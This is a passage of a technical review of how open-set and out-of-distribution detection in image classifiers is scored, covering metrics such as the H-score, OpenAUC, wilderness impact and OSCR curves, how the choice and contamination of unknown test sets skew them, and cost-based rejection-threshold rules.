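F1 and the H-score are both harmonic means, but F1 depends on π because one of its components is precision, while the H-score combines two rates that don't depend on π. The H-score is zero if either rate is zero, so a classifier that accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero, whereas its balanced accuracy is 0.5. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* that classifiers built from one yes-or-no test per class may reject everything from a new domain, including inputs that belong to known classes. The H-score is useful here because it would be near zero for such a classifier, even though the URR would be excellent.

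Normalized accuracy leaves the weight to the researcher:

NA = λ·(accuracy on known inputs) + (1 − λ)·(accuracy on unknown inputs)

If the two accuracies are CCR and URR, the score doesn't depend on π as long as λ stays fixed. Setting λ to 1 − π turns the score into open-set accuracy, so a researcher who adjusts λ to match each test set makes the score depend on π again. Two papers that use different values of λ also report different scores under the same name.

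Choosing a fixed weight amounts to choosing an unknown share. With λ at one half, normalized accuracy equals open-set accuracy on a test set where half the inputs are unknown. The lenient system of the previous section, with a CCR of 0.92 and a URR of 0.40, scores 0.66, and the strict one, with 0.80 and 0.85, scores 0.825. The strict system also has the higher H-score, 0.82 to 0.56. Because the weighting in both scores is fixed, they would give this ranking on any test set, even one with 5 percent unknown inputs, where the lenient system is more accurate.

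### Inner, Outer, Halfpoint and Overall scores

Komorniczak and Ksieniewicz recommend against F-scores and accuracy for open-set tests and propose four scores based on balanced accuracy. With multiple classes, balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each class. The Inner score is closed-set accuracy with each known class weighted equally. The Outer score is balanced accuracy at separating known inputs from unknown ones, regardless of which known class is predicted. The Halfpoint score uses only known inputs but, unlike the Inner score, counts a rejection as an error. The Overall score treats "unknown" as one more class and averages the accuracy on all classes.

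They tried the scores on small networks that learned some of the CIFAR-10 classes of animals and vehicles, with house-number digits from the SVHN collection as unknown inputs. In the setting with the highest openness, which had two known classes, OpenMax came out like this:

| Score | OpenMax |
|---|---|
| Inner | 0.853 |
| Outer | 0.500 |
| Halfpoint | 0.000 |
| Overall | 0.333 |

OpenMax rejected every known input but still had the best Inner score of the four methods tested. This was possible because the Inner score replaces each rejection with the method's best guess among the known classes. Its Outer score is the average of a TPR of 0 and a URR of 1, and its Overall score is the average of 0, 0 and 1.

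At the lowest openness, OpenMax also had an Outer score of 0.500, but it got this score by rejecting no unknown inputs. Its Overall and Halfpoint scores were both 0.453, and they can be equal only if no unknown inputs were rejected. A method can therefore get an Outer score of one half by accepting everything or by rejecting everything, and readers need the Halfpoint score to tell which it did.

The Halfpoint values may be hard to compare across settings. In that low-openness setting, OpenMax had an Inner score of 0.518 and a Halfpoint score of 0.453. It accepted practically every input, so rejected known inputs can hardly explain the drop. There were seven known classes, and 0.518 × 7/8 is 0.453. The calculation apparently included the unknown class in the average and gave it a score of zero, although the Halfpoint score uses no unknown inputs. If so, the maximum Halfpoint score is 7/8 with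 seven known classes and only 2/3 with two.

None of the four scores depends on π, but the Overall score depends on the number of known classes. With K known classes, URR has a weight of 1/(K + 1) in the Overall score. This weight is one third in the two-class setting and about 0.1% with 1,000 classes, so a classifier with 1,000 classes could accept every unknown input with almost no reduction in its Overall score.

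### Wilderness impact in object detection

An object detector draws boxes around objects in an image and assigns each box a class. Tests have long penalized boxes that it should not have drawn. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, objected that this penalty does not distinguish unknown objects mistaken for known ones from background textures mistaken for objects. Their examples include detectors trained on 20 classes and run on pictures of elephants, clocks and tools, none of which were among the 20. One detector labeled a box "cow" with a confidence of 0.96.

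They proposed a score, wilderness impact, to isolate the effect of unknown objects on precision:

WI = (precision without unknown objects / precision with unknown objects) − 1

Precision here is the fraction of boxes with the right class. Unknown objects add wrong boxes but no right ones, so the ratio simplifies to the number of unknown objects detected as known divided by the number of detections that the system makes without them. The same arithmetic works for a classifier. In the 150-input example, precision is 80/84 on the known inputs alone and 80/104 on the mix, so WI is 20/84, or 0.24. In terms of rates,

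WI = [π / (1 − π)] · (FPR / TPR)

The score is proportional to the number of unknown inputs per known input, so another 50 unknown inputs of the same kind would double it to 0.48. *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (2022) reports WI at a recall of 0.8. This puts detectors at a comparable operating point on known objects, but WI will still differ between test sets with different numbers of unknown objects.

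The absolute open-set error, which researchers often report beside WI, is the number of unknown objects that a detector labels as known, so it grows with the test set. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) divides this count by the number of labelled unknown objects to make it comparable across datasets. The normalized open-set error is the counterpart of FPR and doesn't depend on the unknown share.

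A low normalized error is less reassuring than a low FPR in classification, because a detector can also miss an object completely. A detector that draws no boxes would have an error of zero. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (2022) raises a related objection, that WI and the absolute error measure how well a system detects known objects but not how well it detects unknown ones. Montoya and colleagues therefore add unknown recall, the fraction of unknown objects that the system detects as unknown.

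Ignored objects also undermine AUROC and FPR at 95 percent TPR in object detection. Researchers calculate both scores from the boxes that a detector draws, so an image without boxes contributes nothing. Montoya and colleagues found that a detector trained on driving scenes drew no box above its confidence threshold in 59 percent of the images in one set of unknown objects. The published scores for that set may not depend on the unknown share, but they leave out the 59 percent of images where the detector missed the object.

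### The OSCR curve and OpenAUC

The open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve plots CCR against FPR as the threshold changes. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* introduced it, adapting a curve from face recognition, where a system has to identify people on a list and ignore everyone else. CCR uses only known inputs and FPR only unknown ones, so π doesn't affect the curve. At the lowest threshold, the system accepts every input, so FPR is 1 and CCR equals closed-set accuracy. The example system's curve passes through an FPR of 0.40 and a CCR of 0.80, and ends at an FPR of 1 and a CCR of 0.90.

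Unlike AUROC, the curve shows whether the labels are right and how the system performs at each level of false acceptance. Most applications need a low FPR, which is why *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) draws that axis on a logarithmic scale. It also reports that some methods give so many inputs a probability of 1, to any reasonable precision, that no threshold can produce a low FPR. Their curves stop partway across the plot, so the area under them can't be calculated. The curve also depends on the mix of known classes. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* warns that CCR can be biased if some classes have more test images than others.

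Classifiers are easier to rank by a single number than by a curve. *OpenAUC* defines one such number, also called OpenAUC, as the area under a slightly generalised OSCR curve. It proves that this area is the probability that, for a known and an unknown input drawn at random, the classifier labels the known input correctly and gives it the higher confidence score. One can calculate OpenAUC by ranking every mislabelled known input below all the unknown ones and then computing an ordinary AUROC.

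OpenAUC therefore can't exceed either closed-set accuracy or AUROC. On photographs of bird species, with other species as unknown inputs, a plain softmax classifier had a closed-set accuracy of 0.781, an AUROC of 0.797 and an OpenAUC of 0.672. The first two numbers don't determine the third, which could have been anywhere from 0.578, if mislabelled birds had the highest scores, to 0.781.

### Failures that a score can hide

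*OpenAUC* argues that older scores can hide a complete failure on unknown inputs. Its proofs exchange predictions between inputs, and the first concerns the open-set F-score, which calculates precision and recall for the known classes only and counts accepted unknown inputs as false positives. Suppose a classifier correctly rejects a fox, which belongs to no known class, and labels a cat "dog". If it instead rejects the cat and labels the fox "dog", the cat class still has one missed cat and the dog class still has one false positive. The F-score is therefore the same, even though the classifier now accepts one more unknown input.

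Repeating the exchange gives two systems like these, tested on ten cats, ten dogs and five foxes:

| | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| System P: cats | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| System P: dogs | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| System P: foxes | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| System Q: cats | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| System Q: dogs | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| System Q: foxes | 2 | 3 | 0 |

System P rejects every fox and System Q rejects none. Each system labels 20 animals, 15 of them correctly, and there are 20 known animals, so precision, recall and F-score are all 0.75 for both. The class-by-class form of Youden's index, which *OpenAUC* uses, is also the same for both, because each system wrongly labels 2 of the 15 non-cats as cats and 3 of the 15 non-dogs as dogs. The H-score, however, is 0.86 for System P and zero for System Q.

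If precision pools all classes, it is the selective accuracy of the previous section, and recall is CCR. The two systems have the same F-score, and whether that is a flaw depends on what the user needs. A user who only receives labels gets 20 from either system, 5 of them wrong. The systems differ greatly for a user who needs to find the foxes, or for whom calling a fox "dog" is a worse mistake than calling a cat "dog".

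The exchange also works in fewer cases than the paper claims. The paper says that the F-score can stay the same even if the system accepts every unknown input, as long as the known classes have at least as many false positives as there are correctly rejected unknown inputs. But each exchange requires a known input accepted with the wrong label, and the false positives also include unknown inputs that the system already accepts. The 150-input example has only four known inputs accepted with the wrong label. Exchanging all four would lower URR from 0.60 to 0.52 and leave the F-score at 0.78. After that, every further unknown input the system accepted would lower the F-score. The exchange can therefore hide only as many failures as there are known inputs accepted with the wrong label, and a very accurate classifier has few of these.

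Results on bird photographs agree with the proof. *OpenAUC* used three sets of unknown species, from easy to hard. For the softmax classifier, AUROC fell from 0.797 on the easy set to 0.669 on the hard set, while the pooled F-score rose slightly, from 0.690 to 0.708. Each F-score was calculated at the best threshold for its set, which would have reduced the differences between sets. Different numbers of unknown images could also have contributed, since the F-score depends on π.

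The argument against normalized accuracy is weaker. This time the classifier starts by rejecting both a fox and a cat, and the exchange makes it label both "cat". *OpenAUC* concludes that normalized accuracy rises, but its formula for accuracy on unknown inputs divides the correctly rejected unknown inputs by all rejected inputs, which gives rejection precision, not URR. In the 150-input example, 16 such exchanges would raise rejection precision from 0.65 to 1 and lower URR from 0.60 to 0.28. No further exchanges would be possible, because the system would have no rejected known inputs left. So even on the paper's own definition, the exchange doesn't lead the system to accept every unknown input.

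With URR in the formula, whether an exchange raises the score depends on λ. Each exchange raises CCR by one over the number of known inputs and lowers URR by one over the number of unknown ones. With 100 known inputs, 50 unknown ones and λ at one half, the gain in CCR adds 0.005 to the score and the loss in URR subtracts 0.010. If λ equals the share of known inputs, the two effects cancel, since the system has traded one error for another. The exchange raises the score only if λ is larger, and choosing a larger λ means deciding that known inputs matter more. However, *OpenAUC* found on two image collections that normalized accuracy was highest at thresholds that rejected very few unknown inputs. A precision in place of URR would tend to produce this pattern, because precision is usually highest when a system rejects only the inputs with the lowest confidence.

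The paper's most convincing argument is against reporting closed-set accuracy and AUROC side by side. It uses three inputs: a correctly labelled cat with a score of 0.9, a fox (from no known class) with 0.6, and a mislabelled cat with 0.3. A threshold of 0.7 accepts the first cat and rejects the other two animals. If the cats swap scores, any threshold that rejects the fox also rejects the correctly labelled cat, and OpenAUC falls from one half to zero. Closed-set accuracy and AUROC both stay at one half, so no sum or product of them changes.

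OpenAUC doesn't detect every failure either. In the cats-and-dogs example, it is 0.75 for System P and could also be 0.75 for System Q, if Q's 15 correctly labelled animals all scored above the foxes. Q's ranking would then be as good as P's, and Q would fail only because its threshold was too low, which OpenAUC doesn't take into account.

The paper does prove a lower limit on URR. If a system has an OpenAUC of k and its threshold rejects a fraction a of known inputs, then

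URR ≥ 1 − (1 − k)/a

If a system has an OpenAUC of 0.95 and rejects a tenth of known inputs, it must reject at least half of the unknown ones. This lower bound is above zero only when the share of known inputs rejected exceeds 1 minus the OpenAUC. On TinyImageNet, the hardest of the paper's six main benchmarks, the best OpenAUC was 0.759, so an operator would have to reject more than 24 percent of known inputs before the formula guaranteed that any unknown ones were rejected.

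### Equal AUROC, different results in use

A score that doesn't depend on the unknown share can't determine how a system will perform at a particular share. Suppose two detectors are attached to classifiers with a closed-set accuracy of 0.90. Both detectors produce the same distribution of scores over known inputs and the same distribution over unknown ones, so they have the same AUROC and, at any threshold, the same TPR and FPR. Suppose the chosen threshold gives a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30. With one detector, the known inputs that the classifier mislabelled score lower than all other known inputs, and they are the only known inputs rejected. The other detector's scores are unrelated to whether the label is right.

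| | CCR | Selective accuracy at π = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Low scores for mislabelled inputs | 0.90 | 0.997 |
| Scores unrelated to mistakes | 0.81 | 0.897 |

The first system gives a wrong label about once in 300 and the second about once in ten. Almost all of the difference comes from known inputs, since only 1 percent of the stream is unknown. OpenAUC would give these two systems different scores, but it can also give equal scores to detectors that behave very differently.

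If a classifier labels every known input correctly, OpenAUC equals AUROC. Two different detectors used with such a classifier can both have an AUROC of 0.80. The first, the label-finder, gives 60 percent of known inputs higher scores than any unknown input, and its scores for the other 40 percent are distributed like those of the unknown inputs. The second, the unknown-finder, gives 60 percent of unknown inputs lower scores than any known input, and its scores for the other 40 percent are distributed like those of the known inputs.

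Suppose 1 percent of a stream of 10,000 inputs is unknown, and each detector rejects 60 of those 100 unknown inputs. The unknown-finder rejects nothing else, so its rejection precision is 1. The label-finder also has to reject 2,376 known inputs, or 24 percent of them, so its rejection precision is 0.02. Their selective accuracy is nearly the same, at 0.996 for the unknown-finder and 0.995 for the label-finder.

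At an unknown share of 90 percent, the label-finder is the better choice for a user who needs reliable labels. With a high threshold, it accepts 600 of the 1,000 known inputs and no unknown ones, so every label it gives is right. The unknown-finder accepts all 1,000 known inputs but also 3,600 of the 9,000 unknown ones, so its selective accuracy is 0.22. Raising its threshold wouldn't help, because it would reject the remaining known and unknown inputs at the same rate.

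## Does it matter which unknown inputs are mixed in?

URR, FPR and AUROC depend on which unknown inputs the tester chose, though not on how many. Open-set accuracy depends on both, because the unknown share π sets the weight of URR and the kind of unknown input affects URR itself. Suppose a system has a CCR of 0.80 and rejects 99 percent of random noise but only 60 percent of animals that look like its known classes. If half the test inputs are unknown, its open-set accuracy is 0.895 when they are noise and 0.70 when they are these animals.

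If a test set contains several kinds of unknown input, URR is a weighted average,

URR = Σₖ wₖ·URRₖ

where wₖ is the fraction of the unknown inputs that belong to kind k. FPR and AUROC average in the same way. A tester can therefore improve all three scores by replacing difficult unknown inputs with easy ones, without changing π or the system. Difficulty usually rises with similarity. Near unknowns closely resemble the known classes, and far unknowns do not.

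### Noise, other datasets and held-out classes

*Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (Roady, Hayes and colleagues, 2019) kept the networks fixed and changed only the unknown images. One network was trained on 500 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which are mostly objects and animals, and another on 217 of the 434 kinds of scene in the Places dataset. Each test combined 10,000 known and 10,000 unknown images, so π was always one half. The unknown images were Gaussian noise, photographs from the other dataset, or photographs of the classes held out of training. The table gives AUROC for the largest softmax probability and for ODIN, which rescales the softmax output and slightly alters each image before scoring it.

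| Unknown images | ImageNet, softmax | ImageNet, ODIN | Places, softmax | Places, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.758 | 0.889 |
| The other collection | 0.823 | 0.906 | 0.604 | 0.499 |
| Held-out classes | 0.785 | 0.852 | 0.589 | 0.474 |

On ImageNet, ODIN separates noise perfectly and held-out classes much less well. On Places it does well on noise and slightly worse than chance on held-out scenes. (The noise test also favoured every method that needed tuning, because Roady and colleagues tuned on noise.)

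The kind of unknown input can also change which score ranks higher. On Places, ODIN leads softmax by 0.131 on noise and trails it by 0.115 on held-out classes. If a test set mixed the two, ODIN would lead whenever noise made up more than 47 percent of the unknown images. Two testers with the same network, known images and π could therefore recommend different scores because they mixed the unknown images differently.

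Noise is a weak test because a detector can recognise it without any information about classes. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, whereas each pixel in Gaussian or uniform noise is independent. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* argues that noise doesn't show how a method reacts to unknown classes. A failure on noise is still informative. With Places as the known data, the softmax score reached only 0.758 on noise, which Roady and colleagues attribute to the network's low closed-set accuracy of 55 percent, against 78 percent on ImageNet.

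Photographs from another collection have natural image statistics, but they may differ from the known images in framing, resolution or typical subject as well as in class. A detector can succeed on them by recognising the collection's style. Holding out classes from the same collection as the known images removes most of these cues and comes closest to testing whether the detector can tell that an image belongs to a new class.

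The order of difficulty varies by detector. Roady and colleagues also tried a score based on the Mahalanobis distance between an image's internal features and the average features of each known class. On ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.886 for noise, 0.592 for Places photographs and 0.689 for held-out classes, so the Places photographs were harder to detect than the held-out classes.

Training can also change which unknown inputs are easiest to detect. In another version of the ImageNet network, Roady and colleagues added Places photographs to the training data as examples to reject. The AUROC of the softmax score on Places photographs rose from 0.823 to 0.910. On held-out ImageNet classes it rose by only 0.01, to 0.795, and on noise it fell from 0.976 to 0.905. A test using only Places photographs would have greatly overstated the benefit for new classes in general.

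### The ImageNet similarity protocols

*Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* uses WordNet to grade how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones. WordNet is a tree of word meanings in which "hunting dog" lies below "dog" and "dog" below "animal". The paper's three protocols choose known and unknown classes at different distances in the tree, and a separate network is trained on the known classes of each. The last two columns give CCR at an FPR of 0.1 for ordinary softmax training and for the entropic open-set loss (EOS). EOS uses extra "negative" classes to teach the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for inputs that belong to none of them.

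| Protocol | Known classes | Unknown classes | Closed-set accuracy, softmax | CCR, softmax | CCR, EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 kinds of dog | 166 non-animals | 0.678 | 0.549 | 0.667 |
| P2 | 30 kinds of hunting dog | 55 other four-legged animals | 0.683 | 0.443 | 0.476 |
| P3 | 151 mixed classes | 164 classes from the same categories | 0.777 | 0.540 | 0.568 |

When the threshold lets through a tenth of the unknown images, the softmax networks keep 81 percent of their correct labels in P1, 65 percent in P2 and 70 percent in P3. EOS preserves almost all the correct labels in P1 but helps much less in P2 and P3. Comparing protocols doesn't isolate the effect of similarity, however, because the known classes, the amount of training data and the closed-set accuracy also change. P1 and P3 have almost the same softmax CCR because the P3 network starts from a higher accuracy and loses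 more of it.

P1 allows a cleaner comparison. Its negative classes are four-legged animals other than dogs, which the ordinary softmax network never saw in training. *Large-Scale Evaluation* tested that network on the same 5,800 dog photographs twice, mixed once with these other animals and once with non-animals. AUROC was 0.781 with the animals and 0.881 with the non-animals. At an FPR of 0.1, the network correctly classified 44 percent of the dogs in the first test and 55 percent in the second.

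EOS training on the negative classes reversed the order, raising AUROC to 0.993 against new photographs of the other animals and to 0.966 against non-animals. The animals were still unknown classes, since the network had no label for them, and they looked as much like dogs as before. How hard an unknown class is to reject therefore depends on the training data as well as on its resemblance to the known classes.

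Distance in WordNet is also an imperfect measure of resemblance. P3's negative and unknown classes come from the same categories, so they should be about equally hard for a network trained on neither. But the ordinary softmax network had an AUROC of 0.736 on the negative classes and 0.801 on the unknown ones, a difference of more than six points between two groups that are equally near in WordNet.

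The 2024 evaluation combined three training methods with five confidence scores, giving 15 systems per protocol. Their results differed widely on far unknowns. In P1, replacing the softmax probability with the largest raw logit raised CCR from 0.32 to 0.50 at an FPR of 0.01. At an FPR of 0.001, EOS training with OpenMax had a CCR of 0.36, compared with 0.08 for the ordinary softmax system.

Most of these advantages disappeared in P3, but the paper goes slightly too far in concluding that no technique gave a reasonable improvement over thresholding softmax probabilities when known and unknown classes were similar. At an FPR of 0.1, the raw logit had a lower CCR than the softmax probability, 0.519 against 0.540. But the raw logit could reach an FPR of 0.01, with a CCR of 0.21, while no threshold on the softmax probability brought FPR that low, so an operator who needs few false acceptances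 would still prefer the logit.

### Near and far unknowns in 2026

*SmoothOperator* reports recent results on the Semantic Shift Benchmark of Vaze and co-workers, which covers birds, aircraft and cars. Each subject has its own set of known classes, with "Easy" and "Hard" sets of unknown classes graded by similarity to the known ones. SpHOR, one of the training methods tested, groups the internal features of each known class into a compact cluster. The table gives SpHOR's AUROC, averaged over three training runs, for the softmax probability and for PostMax, the normalised score of Cruz and colleagues.

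| Images | Softmax, Easy | PostMax, Easy | Softmax, Hard | PostMax, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.808 | 0.825 | 0.722 | 0.710 |
| Aircraft | 0.844 | 0.863 | 0.780 | 0.757 |
| Cars | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.814 | 0.811 |

AUROC is 6 to 12 points lower when the unknown classes are Hard rather than Easy. By comparison, the training change proposed in *SmoothOperator* raised SpHOR's AUROC by about one point at most. For birds and aircraft, PostMax is the better score when the unknown classes are Easy, but softmax is better when they are Hard. For cars, the two scores differ too little to matter.

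An operator who expects both Easy and Hard unknown inputs can weight the results by the proportion of each. For aircraft, PostMax gains 1.9 points on Easy classes and loses 2.4 on Hard ones, so it has the higher average only if at least 56 percent of the unknown inputs are like the Easy set. Few operators know this proportion, and it may be harder to estimate than π because someone must judge how similar each unknown input is to the known classes.

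### Contaminated unknown sets

Some images in "unknown" sets show a known class. Most collections give each photograph one label, even if it contains several objects. Roady and colleagues removed the 18 classes that ImageNet and Places share, but if toasters are a known class, comparing class names won't reveal a toaster in a photograph labelled "kitchen". AUROC is lower for foreign photographs than for noise, and part of that difference may therefore come from this contamination, which can't affect noise.

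The effect on URR is easy to calculate. Let c be the fraction of the supposedly unknown images that really show a known class, and assume that the system accepts them as often as other known inputs. Then

measured URR = (1 − c)·URR + c·(1 − TPR)

A system with a TPR of 0.95 and a true URR of 0.90 has a measured URR of 0.815 if c is 0.10. If c is 0.40, roughly the level that Rabinowitz and colleagues gave for the 21K-P collection, the measured URR falls to 0.56. Even a perfect system would have a measured URR of only 0.60 at that level, because the test counts correct acceptances of known-class inputs as failures. A system that rejected everything would have a measured URR of 1.

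Contamination also shrinks the measured differences between systems. If two systems have equal TPRs, a true gap of ten points in URR shrinks to six when c is 0.40. Contamination similarly lowers AUROC. If the contaminated images receive the same scores as other known inputs, they contribute an AUROC of 0.5, so at the same c a true AUROC of 0.95 is measured as 0.77.

A small amount of contamination matters most in tests that require a low FPR. If 2% of the supposedly unknown images actually belong to known classes (c = 0.02), and the system accepts them at the same rate as other known inputs, they add 0.02·TPR to the measured FPR. To bring the measured FPR down to 0.01, the system would have to reject at least half of all known inputs, even if it never accepted a truly unknown one.

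Assuming normal acceptance may overstate these effects. A contaminating object is often small or one of several in the picture, and Li and colleagues found that photographs with several objects receive low confidence. The system would then reject more contaminated images than the formula predicts, and its measured URR would fall less.

*In or Out?* (2023), by Bitterwolf and co-workers, found that contaminated test sets had made many detectors look worse than they are. But many combinations of detector and classifier still failed even basic checks, known as unit tests in the paper. The paper also introduced NINCO, the set of 64 unknown classes on which Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ResNet-50.

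*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes NINCO and a larger set, ImageNet-OOD, which has 31,807 images from 637 classes. The ImageNet-OOD images come from the wider ImageNet collection, which limits differences in style, and people checked them for known classes. NINCO's 5,879 images would be enough to measure URR to within about 1.3 percentage points if they were independent. But a classifier tends to get images of the same class right or wrong together, so the number of classes may limit precision more than the number of images.

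Checking an unknown set for known objects doesn't make it representative. The same paper describes ImageNet-O, whose unknown images consistently lead models to give confident labels. A low URR on ImageNet-O is therefore expected, and is weak evidence of how often a system would accept unknown images not chosen for their difficulty.

### Misclassified known inputs

The known inputs in a test set also affect the scores. In *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments*, Lee, Byun and colleagues (2024) varied the fraction of known images that the classifier had mislabelled. The classifier was CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, and the confidence score was entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly over the classes. They compared entropy alone with their own method, MixDiff, which blends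 each image with others and checks whether the model's uncertainty changes as it would for a typical image of the predicted class. The figures are averages over five image benchmarks.

| Known images misclassified, as reported | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, MixDiff with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| 25% | 0.857 | 0.891 |
| 50% | 0.790 | 0.835 |
| 75% | 0.721 | 0.778 |
| 100% | 0.652 | 0.721 |

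The unexpected feature of the entropy column is its top row. AUROC is an average over known inputs, so if m is the misclassified fraction,

AUROC = (1 − m)·a + m·b

where a is the AUROC for correctly labelled known inputs and b the AUROC for misclassified ones. This is a straight line in m. From 25 to 100 percent, the entropy figures fall by 6.7 to 6.9 points at each step, as they should, but from 0 to 25 percent they fall by only 3.4. Extending the line to zero gives 0.925 instead of 0.891.

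The row labelled 0 percent probably describes the ordinary test sets, on which CLIP misclassified about 12 percent of the known images. Lee and colleagues report the same entropy average for those sets, 89.11 percent, and the line predicts 89.2 percent at that error rate. If the row does describe those sets, the full effect of misclassified known inputs is 27 points, not the 24 that the table shows.

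With a at 0.925 and b at 0.652, raising closed-set accuracy from 0.75 to 0.90 would increase AUROC from 0.857 to 0.898 even if the model became no better at separating unknown inputs from either group of known ones. A tester could get the same increase by leaving out difficult known images. But a weaker version of CLIP, with an accuracy of 73 percent, had an entropy AUROC of 0.802, below the line's prediction of 0.853 for that accuracy. Its additional mistakes therefore account for less than half of the nine-point gap between the two versions.

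Whether a classifier should reject an input from a known class that it would mislabel depends on the purpose of rejection. A doctor who examines every case that a diagnostic tool rejects wants it to reject the conditions it would have misdiagnosed. But for a biologist who searches rejected photographs for new species, a photograph of a known bird is a false alarm, even if the classifier would have mislabelled it.

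AUROC fits the biologist's goal better than the doctor's, because it rewards a detector for giving known inputs high confidence even when the classifier mislabels them. Suppose a classifier mislabels 12 percent of known inputs, and its detector ranks those below every unknown input and all the correctly labelled ones above. This detector would be ideal for the doctor, but its AUROC would be only 0.88. The OSCR curve favours neither goal, because CCR counts a mislabelled known input as a failure whether or not the system accepts it.

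MixDiff raised AUROC by 0.6 points on what were probably the ordinary test sets and by 6.8 points when every image from a known class was misclassified. Lee and colleagues present the larger gain as a strength. It is one for the biologist, but at the same FPR the doctor would tend to see fewer of the misdiagnosed cases.

### Confidence and novelty

Li and colleagues argue that detectors have trouble with near unknowns because their scores measure the wrong quantity. Scores based on confidence measure how uncertain the classifier is about its label, and scores based on internal features measure how far an input lies from the training data in the network's representation. Neither is the probability that the input belongs to an unknown class. Li and colleagues contend that larger models, more data, combining the two types of score, and training on examples of unknown inputs do not fix this mismatch.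 They add that models that estimate how probable an input is without using class labels have their own limitations.

One defence of the usual scores is that a detector need not measure novelty directly, as long as its score is related to novelty. Even on the Hard classes in *SmoothOperator*, the softmax score ranks a random known image above a random unknown one between 72 and 81 percent of the time. *In or Out?* also found that many detectors appeared to perform better with cleaner data. This defence works better for far unknowns than for near ones, where the score is less closely related to novelty. Training on Places photographs helped only slightly when the unknown inputs were held-out ImageNet classes, which supports Li and colleagues on this point.

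Their strongest claim is that some errors are irreducible. Suppose the network's internal features have the same distribution for a fraction s of the unknown inputs as for known inputs. Any score calculated from those features has an AUROC of one half on that fraction and at most 1 on the rest, so its overall AUROC can't exceed 1 − s/2. A better scoring formula wouldn't raise this limit, but a network that learned different features might.

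Contamination imposes a limit of the same form, with c in place of s. An AUROC of 0.80 could mean that the network can't tell 40 percent of the unknown birds from known species, or that 40 percent of the "unknown" photographs show known species. Someone has to look at the photographs to find out which.

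## How should the rejection threshold be set when the unknown share is uncertain?

So far we have taken the rejection threshold θ as given. An operator has to choose it before using the system, usually without knowing the unknown share π or having seen the unknown inputs the system will receive. To see where each of these matters, we consider the best possible rule for an operator who knows both.

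### The best rule for open-set accuracy

Suppose the operator knows π and the two distributions p_known and p_unknown. Let m(x) be the probability of the most likely known class for an input x, on the assumption that x is a known input. If the system accepts x, it is correct only when x is known and the label is right, which adds (1 − π)·p_known(x)·m(x) to open-set accuracy. If it rejects x, it is correct only when x is unknown, which adds π·p_unknown(x). Open-set accuracy is the total over all inputs, so the best rule takes the larger amount for each one. It rejects x when

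π·p_unknown(x) > (1 − π)·p_known(x)·m(x)

Write g(x) for the density ratio p_unknown(x)/p_known(x), which says how much more common x is among unknown inputs than among known ones. The rule is then to reject when

g(x) > m(x)·(1 − π)/π

Take an input with m = 0.9 and g = 2.

| Unknown share π | Chance that x is unknown | Chance that the label is right | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.74 | accept |
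| 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.47 | either |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.30 | reject |

The decision switches where π/(1 − π) = m/g = 0.45, or π = 0.31. The input and the classifier are the same in every row. At the switching point, the input is still slightly more likely to be known than unknown, but the classifier would mislabel some of the known inputs that look like it.

If π is zero, the rule never rejects an input, even one with m = 0.3. Open-set accuracy counts a rejected known input as an error, so guessing its class never scores worse than rejecting it. An operator who would rather send a doubtful case to a person than risk a wrong label needs a rule that penalizes wrong labels more than rejections.

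### Unequal costs

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the rule for arbitrary costs. Let a wrong label on a known input cost 1, rejecting a known input cost ε₁, labelling an unknown input cost ε₂, and rejecting an unknown input cost ε₃. The cheapest policy is to reject when

(1 − m) + (ε₂ − ε₃)·g·π/(1 − π) > ε₁

Setting ε₁ and ε₂ to 1 and ε₃ to 0 gives back the rule for open-set accuracy.

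Suppose instead that a person checks every rejected input at a cost of 0.2, and that labelling an unknown input costs 5. For the input with m = 0.9 and g = 2, the left side is 0.1 + 9.6·π/(1 − π), which exceeds 0.2 once π is above about 0.01. The operator should therefore reject this input at almost any realistic unknown share, whereas under open-set accuracy rejection became the better choice only above 0.31. With these costs, the operator should also reject any input with m below 0.8, even if no unknown inputs arrive.

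The rule depends on the unknown share π and the penalty for labelling an unknown input only through the product (ε₂ − ε₃)·π/(1 − π). A tenfold error in the odds of an unknown input, π/(1 − π), is therefore as harmful as a tenfold error in the difference in penalties, ε₂ − ε₃, which few operators know precisely either.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, arrive at the same kind of rule. They use a weight c_in for rejected known inputs, a weight c_out for accepted unknown inputs, and give the remaining weight to wrong labels on known inputs. The rule is to reject when

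(1 − c_in − c_out)·(1 − m) + c_out·g > c_in

The formula no longer contains π only because the weights now depend on it. Maximising open-set accuracy requires all three weights to be one third at π = 0.5, and different weights at any other share.

### Chow's rule

If accepting an unknown input carries no penalty, c_out is zero, the density ratio disappears, and the rule reduces to Chow's rule, which rejects an input when 1 − m exceeds a fixed number. Chow's rule is the best rule for a stream that contains only known inputs. Thresholding the largest softmax probability applies Chow's rule with the network's estimate of m.

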